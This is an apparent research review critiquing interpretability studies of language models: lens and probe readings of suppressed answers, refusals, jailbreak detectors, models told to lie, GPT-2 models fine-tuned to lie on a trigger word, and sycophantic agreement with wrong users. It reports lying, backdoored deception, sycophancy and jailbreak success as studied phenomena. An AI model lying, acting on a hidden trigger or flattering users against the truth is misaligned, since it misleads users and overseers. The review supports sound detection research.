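Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how many times a letter occurs in a word. The correct count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often over 10,000 prompts, so guessing would score 33%. The base models scored close to that. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama spread its answers almost evenly.

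Linear probes did much better than the models, recovering the count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers at the word's last token. When the researchers compared positions in Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, and stayed below 80%.

Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to track the probability of the number the model gave minus the probability of the correct number, over about 100 wrong answers. The gap widened in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP added about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention 9 and its MLP 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the late widening, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP. Larger and chat-trained versions showed similar profiles.

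They conclude that late components suppress a correct answer that the model has computed, but their measurements also fit a weaker explanation. The sample contains only wrong answers, so the gap between the wrong number and the correct one has to end up positive, and it widens whether the correct number loses probability or the wrong one gains it. If the last layers raise the probability of "1" on every prompt, they will seem to suppress the correct answer when the count is 2 and support it when the count is 1. The probes show that the count is available at the word, but the model's accuracy is near chance, so there is little sign that it was about to use the count.

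Both explanations lead to the same warning for studies of lying. Even in a base model with no instruction to deceive, strong default answers are enough to make later layers favour a wrong answer after a probe has found the right one in an earlier layer.

### Wrong answers when the right one is readable

Factual mistakes are the closest innocent counterpart to lies because both are false replies. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) asked each of eight models 500 questions from PopQA, a collection of factual questions. The models, six base and two chat, had 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt began with three worked examples in a plain question-and-answer format, without a chat template.

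A prompt counted as a failure when the first token of the correct answer was not the highest-scoring token at the output, ignoring tokens without a letter or digit. Each model had between 358 and 426 failures. In these cases, the correct answer counted as readable if its highest lens score between 40% and 90% of the network's depth beat the highest score of every decoy, even if it did not rank near the top of the whole vocabulary. The decoys were up to eight answers to other questions of the same type.

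They repeated the test with a version of the tuned lens and with a trained probe. As a control, they trained a second probe of the same design on labels in which a randomly chosen candidate replaced the correct answer.

| Reader | Readable failures, range over eight models |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% |
| Tuned lens | 33.3–42.5% |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8% |
| Probe trained on randomised labels | 10.0–14.9% |
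| All three real readers at once | 9.8–16.0% |

With eight decoys, the correct answer would win by chance one time in nine, or 11%, which is close to the control's rate. The real probe beat the control by 14 to 21 percentage points in every model, so the training procedure alone doesn't explain its result. The control tests only the probe, and the safeguard for the two lenses is the comparison with decoys.

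The logit lens, tuned lens and probe give fairly similar counts of readable failures, but they differ much more on which failures are readable. Of the failures readable with either the logit lens or the tuned lens, only 36–59% were readable with both. For the logit lens and the probe, the overlap was 25–35%. These readings are therefore better evidence about a group of mistakes than about whether the model "knew" the answer to a particular question.

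Some of the failures may be correct answers in different words. The test tracks only the first token of one form of the answer, but PopQA accepts several names for many people and places. By Ruscio and Thompson's counts, the model began with the first token of another accepted name in roughly 3–7% of the failures. If it went on to give that name, the apparent gap between what the model holds and what it says was only a difference in wording.

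A readable answer isn't necessarily close to being the output. The researchers edited the final vector to point towards the correct token as strongly as it typically does when the model succeeds. This put the correct token first in 83–92% of all failures. They also paired readable failures with unreadable ones in which the correct token trailed by a similar margin. The edit worked less often on the readable failures in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, although the difference was statistically clear in only five. Only 31–38% of the edited runs gave a fully correct answer.

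A model can answer a question correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 such questions for each model. They copied the residual stream from the successful run into the failing one at the start of the last quarter of the layers. The correct first token then became the top prediction in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when they copied from a different question. The change in format had kept the right answer from being selected, though the task was the same.

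*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in confident mistakes, defined as wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. For chat models, it included only errors that the model repeated when sampled again. The correct token rarely ranked first and was below rank 50 in more than 35% of cases, and linear probes on the middle layers didn't find it either. These findings are compatible with the PopQA results because a token can rank below 50 in the vocabulary and still beat eight decoys, and because a model may be most confident in a mistake when it has little trace of the right answer. Together, the two studies show that models don't always hold the correct answer internally when they give a false one.

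Ruscio and Thompson and Rana both found that the code for earlier versions of their studies had normalised the last layer's vector twice. In the PopQA study, the faulty readings matched the model's own top token on 16–88% of the test prompts, depending on the model, compared with 96–100% after the correction. For Qwen2.5-3B, the worst affected model, the first version reported that strengthening the correct answer almost never changed the model's choice, but the corrected version reported that it did so in 90.7% of failures. The prompts had also changed, so the error may not account for the whole difference. Comparing the last-layer reading with the model's real output would have revealed the error immediately.

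### How chat training changes the spread

Some researchers compare a chat model with its base version to see what training for refusal or honesty added. But chat training also changes how many different answers a model is likely to give.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) sampled 50 replies to each of eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", from a chat model and from its base version. On all eight prompts, the chat model's most common topic made up a larger share of its replies than the base model's did, and its replies covered fewer topics overall. They conclude that chat models settle on a topic before writing the first token, while base models keep many topics open.

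Counting topics in finished replies shows that the choice is narrow, but not when the model makes it. A second experiment bears on this. The researchers started the reply with a few words on a set topic, such as "Haggis is", after either the open prompt or a request to describe haggis. In the chat model, the rest of the reply had higher entropy after the open prompt, as one would expect if the words had displaced a topic the model had already selected. In the base model, entropy was lower after the open prompt.

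In a third experiment, G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether someone else had written the start of its answer. They replaced the stored attention data for the open prompt with data from the request about a specific topic. In all eight domains, this swap could make the model answer that someone else had written an opening it had freely chosen. The model therefore compares its reply with something stored at the user's message. That could be a planned topic, but the swapped-in message also names a topic, so the model may only have detected a mismatch between its reply and the request. The evidence that chat training narrows the choice of topic is stronger than the evidence for a stored plan.

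Token entropy also falls, by an amount that depends on the text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was about 0.03 bits per token on its own chat replies and 2.5 bits on web pages. Each of five chat models also had lower entropy on its own replies than on the other models' replies to the same prompts. The base version of Llama did not have lower entropy on the chat version's replies than on the other models' replies. An experiment that compares replies a model wrote with replies that researchers supplied can therefore find a difference in entropy unrelated to honesty.

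Huang and colleagues followed a version of Llama-3.1-8B through successive stages of chat training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, narrowed the distribution over the first token. Preference training, which rewards the better of two replies, then increased the top token's lead. Across five pairs of base and chat models and about 22,000 factual questions, the chat models gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 as the base models did.

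Commitment depth changed much less. Huang and colleagues measured it by the lens's top token and found it in the last 15% of the network in every model family they examined. In Mistral-7B, for both correct and incorrect answers, entropy stayed above 2.9 bits and the top token's lead stayed close to zero through layer 26 of 32. The lead then grew to more than 4 logits within three layers. In these readings, the predictions of both base and chat models remain widely dispersed in the middle layers and narrow near the output.

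These depth readings cover only answers with a final probability of at least 0.95. Selecting base and chat answers by the same final confidence makes their curves more alike, so the result doesn't rule out a shift on less certain answers. A shift within the last 15% of the layers would also fit the reported figure.

### Why a base model makes a poor control

The chat template adds another difference, because researchers usually give it to the chat model and not to the base model. Huang and colleagues tested the two influences separately by running the chat models both with their template and with the same plain prompts as the base models. They counted errors with an average token probability of at least 0.95:

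| Model | Base model, plain prompt | Chat model, plain prompt | Chat model, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |

They attribute most of the increase to the changed weights, but their counts don't support this. On plain prompts, the chat models show 51% of the full increase for Mistral, 34% for Qwen and 15% for Llama. The rest appears only when the template is present, so in Qwen and Llama the template accounts for more of the increase than the new weights do on their own.

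If the most likely refusal word has a higher lens probability in a chat model than in its base version, the chat model may refuse more often, or it may only word its refusals in fewer ways. Set mass distinguishes these cases at the output, but a probe trained to separate base activations from chat activations could still detect the narrower range of wordings or the template. Comparing two prompts within one chat model keeps the weights fixed. If both prompts also use the same template and allow the same number of acceptable answers, any remaining difference is much more likely to reflect the decision itself.

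## Readings of refusal

Comparing a refused prompt with an answered one in the same chat model holds the weights and template fixed, but not the number of acceptable openings. Safety training teaches a model to decline in a few stock phrases, while a helpful answer can begin with almost any word, so a refusal usually has a smaller valid-answer set. Any reading that responds to how widely the model spreads probability over openings will separate the two prompts, even if it is unrelated to the choice to refuse.

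### How similar refusals are

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) collected greedy replies from seven chat models to 2,650 prompts from three safety test sets. One of the sets, JailbreakBench, pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on similar topics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 91 of its 100 harmful requests, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". The openings of answers vary much more. When Epifantsev and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct their questions about hazardous knowledge, only 59% of the replies that didn't refuse began with "The" or "To", the two most common openings.

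Refusals are less uniform on other prompts. Across all three test sets, 20% of Qwen2.5's refusals began with words not on a list of known refusal openings, compared with 2.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Of the 715 refusals with unlisted openings from all seven models, 37% deflected the request (for example, "I'm here to provide factual information"), 26% objected to it and 25% refused outright in unusual words. Only 60 began as if to comply, and 31 of those then explicitly declined.

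Wording also varies more when the software samples at a higher temperature, a setting that flattens the output distribution. Howard and colleagues sampled ten replies to each harmful prompt that Qwen2.5 refuses under greedy decoding:

| Share of sampled replies | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals with a listed opening | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Refusals with another opening | 23.1% | 45.2% |
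| All refusals | 95.6% | 92.5% |

Refusals with a listed opening fell by 25 percentage points, but total refusals fell by only 3. Measuring refusal by the listed openings alone would therefore have greatly overstated the change. Temperature acts after the last layer, so the model's activations on the prompt were identical in both columns.

### Low entropy on harmful prompts

If refusals open alike, a model should be unusually sure of its first word when it refuses. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, found that it is. They fine-tuned five copies of each of three chat models on CoQA, a collection of conversational questions, varying the training settings from copy to copy. The group of copies "commits" to an answer if the lowest probability that any copy gives it is above the highest that any copy gives to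 an alternative. They tried this on 250 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 250 ordinary instructions from Dolly, and also measured the entropy of the original models' first token:

| Model | Commits, harmful | Commits, ordinary | Entropy, harmful | Entropy, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 30.4% | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.2% | 38.4% | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2% | 22.8% | 0.02 | 0.33 |

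The copies committed to refusals on harmful prompts. Manchingal and colleagues conclude that "commitment measures the model's agreement with itself", and that neither commitment nor uncertainty can be used to warn of harm. An alarm triggered by high uncertainty would go off mostly on the ordinary instructions.

A total entropy of 0.03 on the harmful prompts means the models were nearly certain to refuse and to begin each refusal with a particular word. The 0.91 on ordinary instructions is harder to interpret. Those instructions give little reason to refuse, so most of the entropy probably comes from the choice among acceptable first words. This difference is therefore poor evidence that Llama is more certain to refuse harmful requests than to answer ordinary ones.

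Agreement between copies also differs from certainty within one model. On harmful prompts, the original Qwen predicted its first token as confidently as the other two models did, but its five copies agreed on only a third of those prompts. Fine-tuning on CoQA may have changed how some copies open their replies.

### What an entropy detector measures

Several proposed detectors nevertheless use entropy to identify jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals. The detector in *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) applies the logit lens to every token of the user's prompt and tracks how entropy changes from one token to the next. The score that works best on Llama and Qwen is the share of steps at which entropy falls. Harmful prompts show the opposite trend in Gemma, so its score counts the steps at which entropy rises.

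At about 69% of the network's depth, this score separated harmful prompts from two sets of ordinary ones with an average AUROC of 0.941 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and 0.759 in Gemma-7b. Nikolenko and colleagues then replaced the ordinary prompts with JailbreakBench's harmless requests, which resemble harmful ones. The averages dropped to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436, meaning that the harmless requests tended to score as more suspicious than the harmful ones. They conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether its meaning is harmful.

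The score probably doesn't track refusal either. It worked even on the Llama and Gemma models, which were base versions with no chat training. The researchers also didn't check whether any model refused. In the middle of a user's prompt, the next-token distribution covers possible continuations of the user's sentence, so its entropy depends on how many continuations the sentence allows.

Prompt length may explain part of the result. In Llama, the highest entropy of any token in the prompt at layer 0 separated the two groups with an average AUROC of 0.930. The model has done almost no processing by layer 0, but a longer prompt has more tokens and so more chances of a high maximum. Nikolenko and colleagues leave a comparison with simple measures such as length to future work. Their formula for the lens also omits the final normalisation, so an activation vector with a larger norm would produce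 a sharper distribution and a lower entropy even if its direction were the same.

### When "sorry" becomes the top token

Howard and colleagues applied the logit lens to the reply itself, using 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that all open with "I'm sorry, but I". They tracked the rank of two tokens through the model's 28 layers (numbered from 0). The tokens were "sorry" and the first token of the clause that declines, such as "cannot", or "can" in "can't".

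| Ranked first at | "sorry" | First token of the declining clause |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 18 | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Layer 22 | 14 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| Last layer | 17 of 17 | 15 of 17 |

In Qwen2.5, all 17 instances of "sorry" first became the top-ranked prediction at layer 22 or 23. Howard and colleagues warn that the ranks show when particular words become the leading prediction and do not identify "a causal refusal decision point".

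The positions of the two tokens show why. "Sorry" is the third token of the reply, so the model computes it after writing "I'm". By then the refusal is under way, and the next word of a stock phrase emerges at layer 22. The clause that declines the request comes even later. Timing the decision would require reading the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

In all seven models, a linear classifier at that earlier position predicted whether the greedy reply would be a refusal, with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996. Information that predicts refusal is therefore available before the first word of the reply. The classifier could be detecting either a decision to refuse or properties of the prompt that usually lead to one.

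### Answer letters against refusals

Epifantsev and colleagues took readings at the end of the prompt in two formats, multiple-choice and open. They used WMDP, a set of 3,668 four-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and removed the options to make the open versions. They sampled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answer to each open question ten times and Qwen3-8B's eight times. Llama refused in 10.1% of these replies and Qwen in 1.3%. In the multiple-choice format, both models almost always gave a letter. Llama chose the correct letter about as often on the questions it mostly refused in open form as on those it never refused.

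They then trained tuned lenses and tracked the correct letter in one format and the usual refusal opening ("I" for Llama, "I" or "As" for Qwen) in the other.

| Layers over which the probability rises | Llama (32 layers) | Qwen (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter, multiple choice | 15–18 | 22–25 |
| Refusal opening, open question | 11–25 | 16–35 |

On multiple-choice prompts, the refusal opening stayed near zero at every layer. The researchers infer that a fast process for choosing letters suppresses a slower one that builds up refusals. But in both models the refusal curve starts to rise several layers before the letter curve, although the letter curve is steeper. These depths therefore don't show that the model settles on a letter before a refusal could begin to form.

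Some of the difference in steepness follows from the number of competing tokens. As an invented example, suppose a token's logit starts level with those of its competitors and gains 1 per layer while theirs stay the same. A letter with 3 competitors starts at a probability of 0.25 and reaches 0.9 after 3.3 layers. A refusal opening with 300 competitors starts near zero and takes 5.1 layers just to climb from 0.05 to 0.9. The refusal seems to build more slowly, although both logits grow at the same rate. This effect is too small to explain a rise over 14 layers in one format and 3 in the other.

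Averaging could also explain part of the gradual rise in the refusal curves, since the published curves are averages over groups of questions. If ten refusals each appeared abruptly, one at each layer from 11 to 20, their average would climb in ten even steps and look gradual. The letter curves are averages too, so their steepness suggests that letters emerge at similar depths on different questions. Curves for single questions would show whether any one refusal builds up slowly.

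The two formats also had separate tuned lenses. A tuned lens learns to match the model's final output, which is nearly always a letter on multiple-choice prompts. The multiple-choice lens can therefore learn to assign high probability to letters and very low probability to "I" at every layer, almost regardless of what the layer contains. The flat refusal curve is thus weak evidence that no refusal was forming on those prompts. Using one lens for both formats would remove the problem.

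Tracking a single refusal token does little harm in Llama, where nearly all refusals open with "I". It is riskier in Qwen. "I" and "As" open 94.4% of its refusals and only 0.8% of its other replies, but refusals are so rare that about 40% of replies with these openings are not refusals.

One result avoids most of these objections. Among open questions, the curve for those Llama refused in more than half of its replies separates from the curve for those it never refused. Both groups have the same format, lens and tracked token, and because "I" covers nearly all of Llama's refusals, its probability is close to their set mass. The researchers sorted the questions by how often Llama refused them, which guarantees a gap at the last layer but does not guarantee that it opens as early as it does, around layer 11. A refusal is therefore already partly predictable at that depth, though the tuned lens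 can predict an outcome before the model has settled it.

### Alignment with the refusal direction

Epifantsev and colleagues also measured how closely activations line up with the refusal direction, which they took from a separate collection of prompts, BeaverTails. Their measure is the cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For Llama at layer 11, the averages were:

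| Prompts | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | 0.34 |
| Mostly refused questions, open | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions, multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless reference prompts | 0.03 |

This reading comes from the token that closes the user's message. The next token is part of the template, so competition between answer letters can't affect the cosine directly, though it can affect the lens curves.

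The formats still differ in their system prompts and in whether they include options, and either difference could move the activations. A cosine also falls if a vector grows in other directions while its component along the refusal direction stays the same. To account for the whole threefold drop, the multiple-choice vectors would have to be about three times as long, which seems unlikely. The published comparison can't rule out a shift along the refusal direction itself, because it has only one harmless reference for both formats. If harmless multiple-choice questions scored well below 0.03, hazardous ones at 0.035 would still stand out from them.

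As with the lens, comparisons within one format are more reliable. Among open questions, the cosine is lowest for those Llama never refuses, higher for those it sometimes refuses, and highest for those it mostly refuses. The multiple-choice versions don't follow this order. In Qwen, all the cosines were close to zero and the refused groups contained only 40 and 27 questions, so the researchers treat that result as only suggestive. They also disabled the attention heads in Llama that promote answer letters, which tests the supposed competition more directly than measuring cosines does.

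### The compliance–refusal margin

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, follow refusal through the words of a reply instead of through the layers. They put 60 harmful requests to four chat models under each of three kinds of jailbreak, which gave 720 replies. At every step they took the model's real output logits and computed

S = (mean of the 10 highest compliance logits) − (mean of the 10 highest refusal logits)

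The refusal list has 26 entries, such as "I cannot", "Sorry" and "illegal", and the compliance list has 21, such as "Sure" and "Step 1". A positive S means compliance words lead. The average of S over the first five tokens predicted which attempts would succeed with an AUROC of 0.771. A simple keyword measure of refusal scored 0.748, so S is only slightly more accurate, but it is available after five tokens.

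The margin S averages the logits of the refusal tokens, and this average doesn't track their total probability. If ten refusal tokens have equal logits, raising one of them by 5 lowers S by 0.5, and so does raising all ten by 0.5. But the first change multiplies their total weight before normalisation by almost 16, and the second by only 1.65. S therefore understates refusals concentrated in one word, which are the usual kind under greedy decoding, whereas top-token readings understate refusals with many wordings.

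The lists themselves overlap. Park and colleagues break each phrase into tokens and keep every piece. Qwen2.5 splits "can't" after "can", so "can" enters the refusal list, and it also enters the compliance list through "You can". The researchers acknowledge that common word pieces and digits get in this way. They tested other lists on 60 of Llama's replies:

| Word lists | Average S before the first word | AUROC |
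|---|---|---|
| Original | +1.55 | 0.967 |
| Without "sorry" | +2.21 | 0.960 |
| More refusal words | −0.43 | 0.964 |
| More compliance words | +4.00 | 0.964 |
| Five entries in all | −2.61 | 0.971 |

The ranking of prompts hardly changes from one word list to another, which suggests that no single word produces the result, though Park and colleagues call this a sanity check because few of the attempts succeeded. But the average S changes sign from list to list, so a positive S doesn't show that a model leans towards complying. Another of their measures, the first step at which S falls below zero, also depends on the list, because a different list would move the zero point.

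Park and colleagues also compared the margin with entropy, which uses no word list. On a small Llama sample, the margin averaged over the reply scored 0.932 and entropy 0.898. They conclude that general properties of the output don't explain the margin's success. But with so few successful attempts, a difference of 0.034 is weak support for that conclusion, and much of the signal could still come from how concentrated the output is.

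Their comparison with one-sided measures is stronger. Over eleven combinations of model and attack, the margin scored 0.787, refusal words alone 0.622 and compliance words alone 0.518. The averages of the two word lists have a correlation of 0.979, and subtracting one from the other removes this shared movement. When the researchers standardised the scores within each model, refusal words alone rose to 0.718 and the margin to 0.806, so about half of the margin's advantage over refusal words alone had come from differences between models.

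The margin also depends on the form of a prompt. A stopping rule based on it never interrupted plain harmless questions, but it interrupted 46% of harmless questions wrapped in the same way as the attacks. In Llama, the margin correlated closely with a direction in the middle layer that separates harmful from harmless prompts. In Qwen, the correlation was reversed for two of the three attacks, which Park and colleagues attribute to the fixed word lists.

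Averaging causes a different problem when the answer is a number. Suppose a base model and its chat version are asked how strongly a cultural group holds some view, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the mean predicted digit is 4.6 for the base model and 3 for the chat version. This difference alone doesn't show that chat training suppressed what the model knew about the group, because a mean of 3 can result from certainty about 3, an even split between 1 and 5, or equal probability on all five digits. If the chat model usually declines to describe the group, most of its probability is on refusal openings, and a mean computed after rescaling the digit probabilities to sum to 1 describes only the small remainder. The total probability of the digits and their full distribution would distinguish these cases.

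### Probes for harmful requests

Some probes look for harm in the request, on the assumption that a model refuses what it recognises as harmful. Howard and colleagues tested one, called a Truncated Polynomial Classifier, which reads the last token of the prompt. They counted how often it flagged prompts that the seven models in fact answered:

| Test set | Answered prompts that the probe flagged |
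|---|---|
| XSTest | 1–14% |
| WildJailbreak | 11–21% |
| JailbreakBench | 61–77% |

A few of the answered JailbreakBench prompts were harmful, so some of these flags were correct about harm, but most were not. Qwen2.5 answered 96 of the 200 prompts. Only about nine of those 96 were harmful, but the probe flagged 72. A threshold that works tolerably on one test set can therefore fail on another whose harmless requests share topics with its harmful ones. JailbreakBench's harmless requests also caused errors in the entropy detector.

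One reason may be that probes can identify the topic of a request almost immediately. Howard and colleagues trained a linear readout to sort harmful prompts into ten categories, such as violence and privacy. In Qwen2.5, its average AUROC was already 0.903 at layer 0, long before "sorry" became the leading prediction, and rose only to 0.937 by layer 22. A control with shuffled labels scored 0.497, so the readout had learned something real about the prompts.

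## Lens readings of lies and of giving way to the user

Lies show the reverse of the imbalance seen in refusals. A lie usually has more possible wordings than the truth, so the spread of probability across wordings tends to make a lying model look less certain than an honest one.

### The capital of Australia, token by token

When Huan and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about the capital of Australia, the logit lens gave different readings at three positions near the end of the prompt:

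| Position | Cities that the lens shows | Entropy | Last layer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question mark | Canberra | about 2 | the token that closes the user's turn |
| Token that opens the assistant's header | New York, Sydney, Perth | about 6 | "assistant" |
| Last token before the reply | Melbourne | – | Melbourne |

The higher entropy at the header token shows that the lens's distribution is wider there than at the question mark. They describe the model as confident at the question mark and hesitant at the header token. But, as with refusals, it may already be determined that the model will lie, and the wider distribution may reflect only the different cities it could name.

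Three competing cities can't explain the whole difference, though. Huan and colleagues give no unit for their entropies, but if they are in bits, dividing probability among three cities adds at most log2(3), or about 1.6, and the two positions differ by 4. Lies alone would explain the gap if the header token had about 16 times as many equally likely answers as the question mark (about 55 times if the entropies are in nats). This is possible, since Llama can name many cities, but the extra entropy could also come from many unrelated tokens with small probabilities. Adding up the probability of all the city names would help distinguish these cases.

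The two positions also require different next tokens, so their entropies could differ even without a lie. Comparing the same position in an honest run is fairer. When Huan and colleagues let Llama answer the question normally, they found the same pattern. An answer appeared in the late layers before it was due, and the last layer switched to the template. They call this "rehearsal" and acknowledge that it is not unique to lying. The lying run differs in that false cities appear at the template tokens, after Canberra has appeared at the question mark. They also claim that the template tokens play a special role in lying, but they base this on ablation, not on the lens.

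Even this comparison is between one true answer and many false ones. Asking the model to name any Australian city would give an honest run with several valid answers. If the entropy at the header token also rose in that run, the rise would not be a sign of lying.

### Counting everything except the truth as a lie

The basic measure of lying in Huan and colleagues, 1 − P(truth), has the advantage of counting all lies, however the model divides probability among them. But it also counts refusals and nonsense, which can dominate the score. If a model gives the correct answer, Canberra, a probability of 0.2, false cities 0.3 and refusal openings 0.5, the lying score is 0.8. At an early layer, the score would be close to 1 on almost any prompt, because the lens gives the right answer hardly any probability there.

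The formula also requires a complete list of the ways to state the truth. In one of Huan and colleagues' experiments on honest answers, the score dropped because the model had switched to another phrasing of the truth, which the automatic check missed. They caught this by reading the outputs.

Their graded score avoids some of these problems, but its average can be ambiguous. The score is 0 for the truth, 3 for gibberish, 6 for a weak lie and 9 for a convincing one. An average of 3 could come from a model that produces only gibberish, or from one that lies convincingly a third of the time and otherwise tells the truth.

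### Lies with only one possible answer

An older design removes the imbalance by allowing only two answers. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) asked LLaMA-2-70b-chat whether simple factual statements were true, instructing it either to be honest or to lie. To exclude errors caused by ignorance, they used only statements that a smaller model, LLaMA-2-7b-chat, had judged correctly with a probability above 0.85. With the best prompts, the larger model answered correctly more than 95% of the time when told to be honest and often less than 5% of the time when told to lie.

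A model limited to answering "True" or "False" could still begin its reply with other words. When it was free to choose how to begin, the lying prompts seemed to produce "False" much too often. Campbell and colleagues traced this to the wording of the replies. When told to lie about a true statement, the model tended to begin with "False!", but when told to lie about a false one, it often began with filler such as "That's simple!" and reached "true" later.

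Suppose a model's reply to a false statement starts with "That's" with probability 0.85, "False" with 0.10 and "True" with 0.05 (invented figures). If we compare only "True" and "False", an honest answer looks twice as likely as a lie. But if "That's" is always followed by "true", 90% of the replies are lies. Campbell and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the start of the reply themselves, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", so that the next word would be "True" or "False".

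With this fixed opening, the model chooses between the same two tokens whether it is honest or lying, so the number of acceptable answers can't explain a difference between honest and lying runs. But the design leaves out much of what an ordinary lie involves, because the model doesn't have to invent a falsehood or choose among several, and it can't refuse or give an evasive reply.

With true-or-false statements, a lie is the exact opposite of the truth, which makes probes harder to interpret. Campbell and colleagues trained probes on individual attention heads to tell true statements from false ones in honest runs, then tested those probes on runs in which the model lied. In the early and middle layers, a fair number of the probes still worked, with accuracies of up to 90%. After about layer 23 of 80, many fell far below chance, some to 10%, so they still separated the statements but with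 the labels reversed. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true, then negates that estimate around layers 19 to 23.

A simpler possibility is that a late-layer probe has learned to detect the word the model is about to output. After a true statement, that word is "True" in an honest run and "False" in a successful lying run, so the probe's labels would reverse in the lying run even if the model's representation of the truth had not changed.

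### Looking for the suppressed truth in GPT-2

If a model works out the truth and then suppresses it, the logit lens might show the truth in the middle layers when the model lies. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) looked for this in GPT-2 models fine-tuned to answer questions wrongly when the prompt contained a trigger word and correctly otherwise. The lens recovered the truth in only 5–15% of cases.

Nyoma attributes the low recovery rate to GPT-2's middle layers not decoding cleanly through the final output matrix. That may be right, although nostalgebraist first got readable results from the logit lens on GPT-2. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have taught the models to go straight from the trigger to a wrong answer, so that there was often no hidden truth to recover. The trigger was also unreliable on new questions. In a related test with no intervention, GPT-2 small correctly answered an average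 of 7.7 out of 20 held-out questions on which it was supposed to lie. The low recovery rate is therefore poor evidence about whether larger chat models compute the truth before they lie.

A second lens reading in the same study worked much better. Nyoma counted how many different tokens ranked first across the upper layers of GPT-2 small and found more in deceptive runs. The count separated deceptive runs from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.92. It separated deceptive runs from those of a second model, which had learned only the wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.97.

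The comparison with the second model is more informative because both models give the same wrong answers. However, the deceptive model had learned two answers to each training question and the other model only one, so the count may reflect the number of answers learned. The measure would also be misleading for open-ended lies, because a run whose top token went from Sydney to Perth to Melbourne would count as unstable even if false cities were far ahead of Canberra throughout.

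### Agreeing with a wrong user

Models also give false answers without being told to lie. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They added a line such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong option. On average, the models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time.

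To find out when this happens inside the network, they applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gave each answer letter x a Decision Score at every layer:

DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

Here l_x is the letter's lens logit, and l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest logits among A, B, C and D. In Llama, the right letter and the user's letter had similar scores through the first ten layers. The right letter then scored higher on plain questions, and the user's letter scored higher on questions that included an opinion, with a turning point near layer 19 of 32.

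This account has good support. Each question appears with and without the opinion, and both versions have four options and one right answer, so the number of valid answers can't explain the separation. Qwen showed a similar pattern. Swapping late activations between the two versions changed the models' answers in both directions. Opinions phrased as "I believe" also produced more agreement than those phrased as "They believe" in all seven models.

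The Decision Score is calculated only from the logits of the fixed set of letters. The letter with the highest logit always scores 1 and the one with the lowest scores 0, however close the logits are, so logits of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 give the same four scores as logits of 2, 5, 8 and 11. The score shows how the letters compare with each other, but not whether the model strongly prefers any of them or is about to produce a letter at all.

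It would also be hard to apply to open questions. If a user claims that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model can give way by starting with "Sydney", "Yes" or "You're right", and it can disagree by starting with "Canberra", "Actually" or "No". Tracking only the two city names could miss most of the ways a model could begin either response.

Wang and colleagues argue that sycophancy has a second stage, in which the model's internal representations diverge. Their evidence is the KL divergence between the lens's full-vocabulary distributions with and without the user's opinion, which stays negligible until the final layers. This measure doesn't require a list of answer letters, but it depends on how much of the total probability is on those letters. Suppose that probability is split 75 to 25 in favour of the right letter without the opinion and 25 to 75 with it, with everything else equal.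 The divergence is 0.008 bits if the letters account for 1% of the total probability, and 0.79 bits if they account for all of it.

The divergence can therefore grow a hundredfold while the preference between the letters stays the same. Ordinary words often outrank answer letters in the middle layers, as described in an earlier section, which could explain why the divergence rises later than the Decision Score. The two "stages" may be a single shift in preference, visible first when only the letters are compared and later across the whole vocabulary.

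The layer where the peak occurs is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues place it around layer 23 for Llama in one passage and at layer 32 in another. Layer 32 is the last layer, where the lens reproduces the model's output. A peak there would mean only that the outputs differ, which was already clear from the models' answers.

The researchers report that the right letter never gains a strong lead when the user has stated an opinion. The curves therefore show that a preference for the right answer fails to form, whereas the word "overridden" in the title suggests that it forms first and then loses. The curves do not show whether the model still holds the relevant knowledge in some other form.

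### How agreement changes during reasoning

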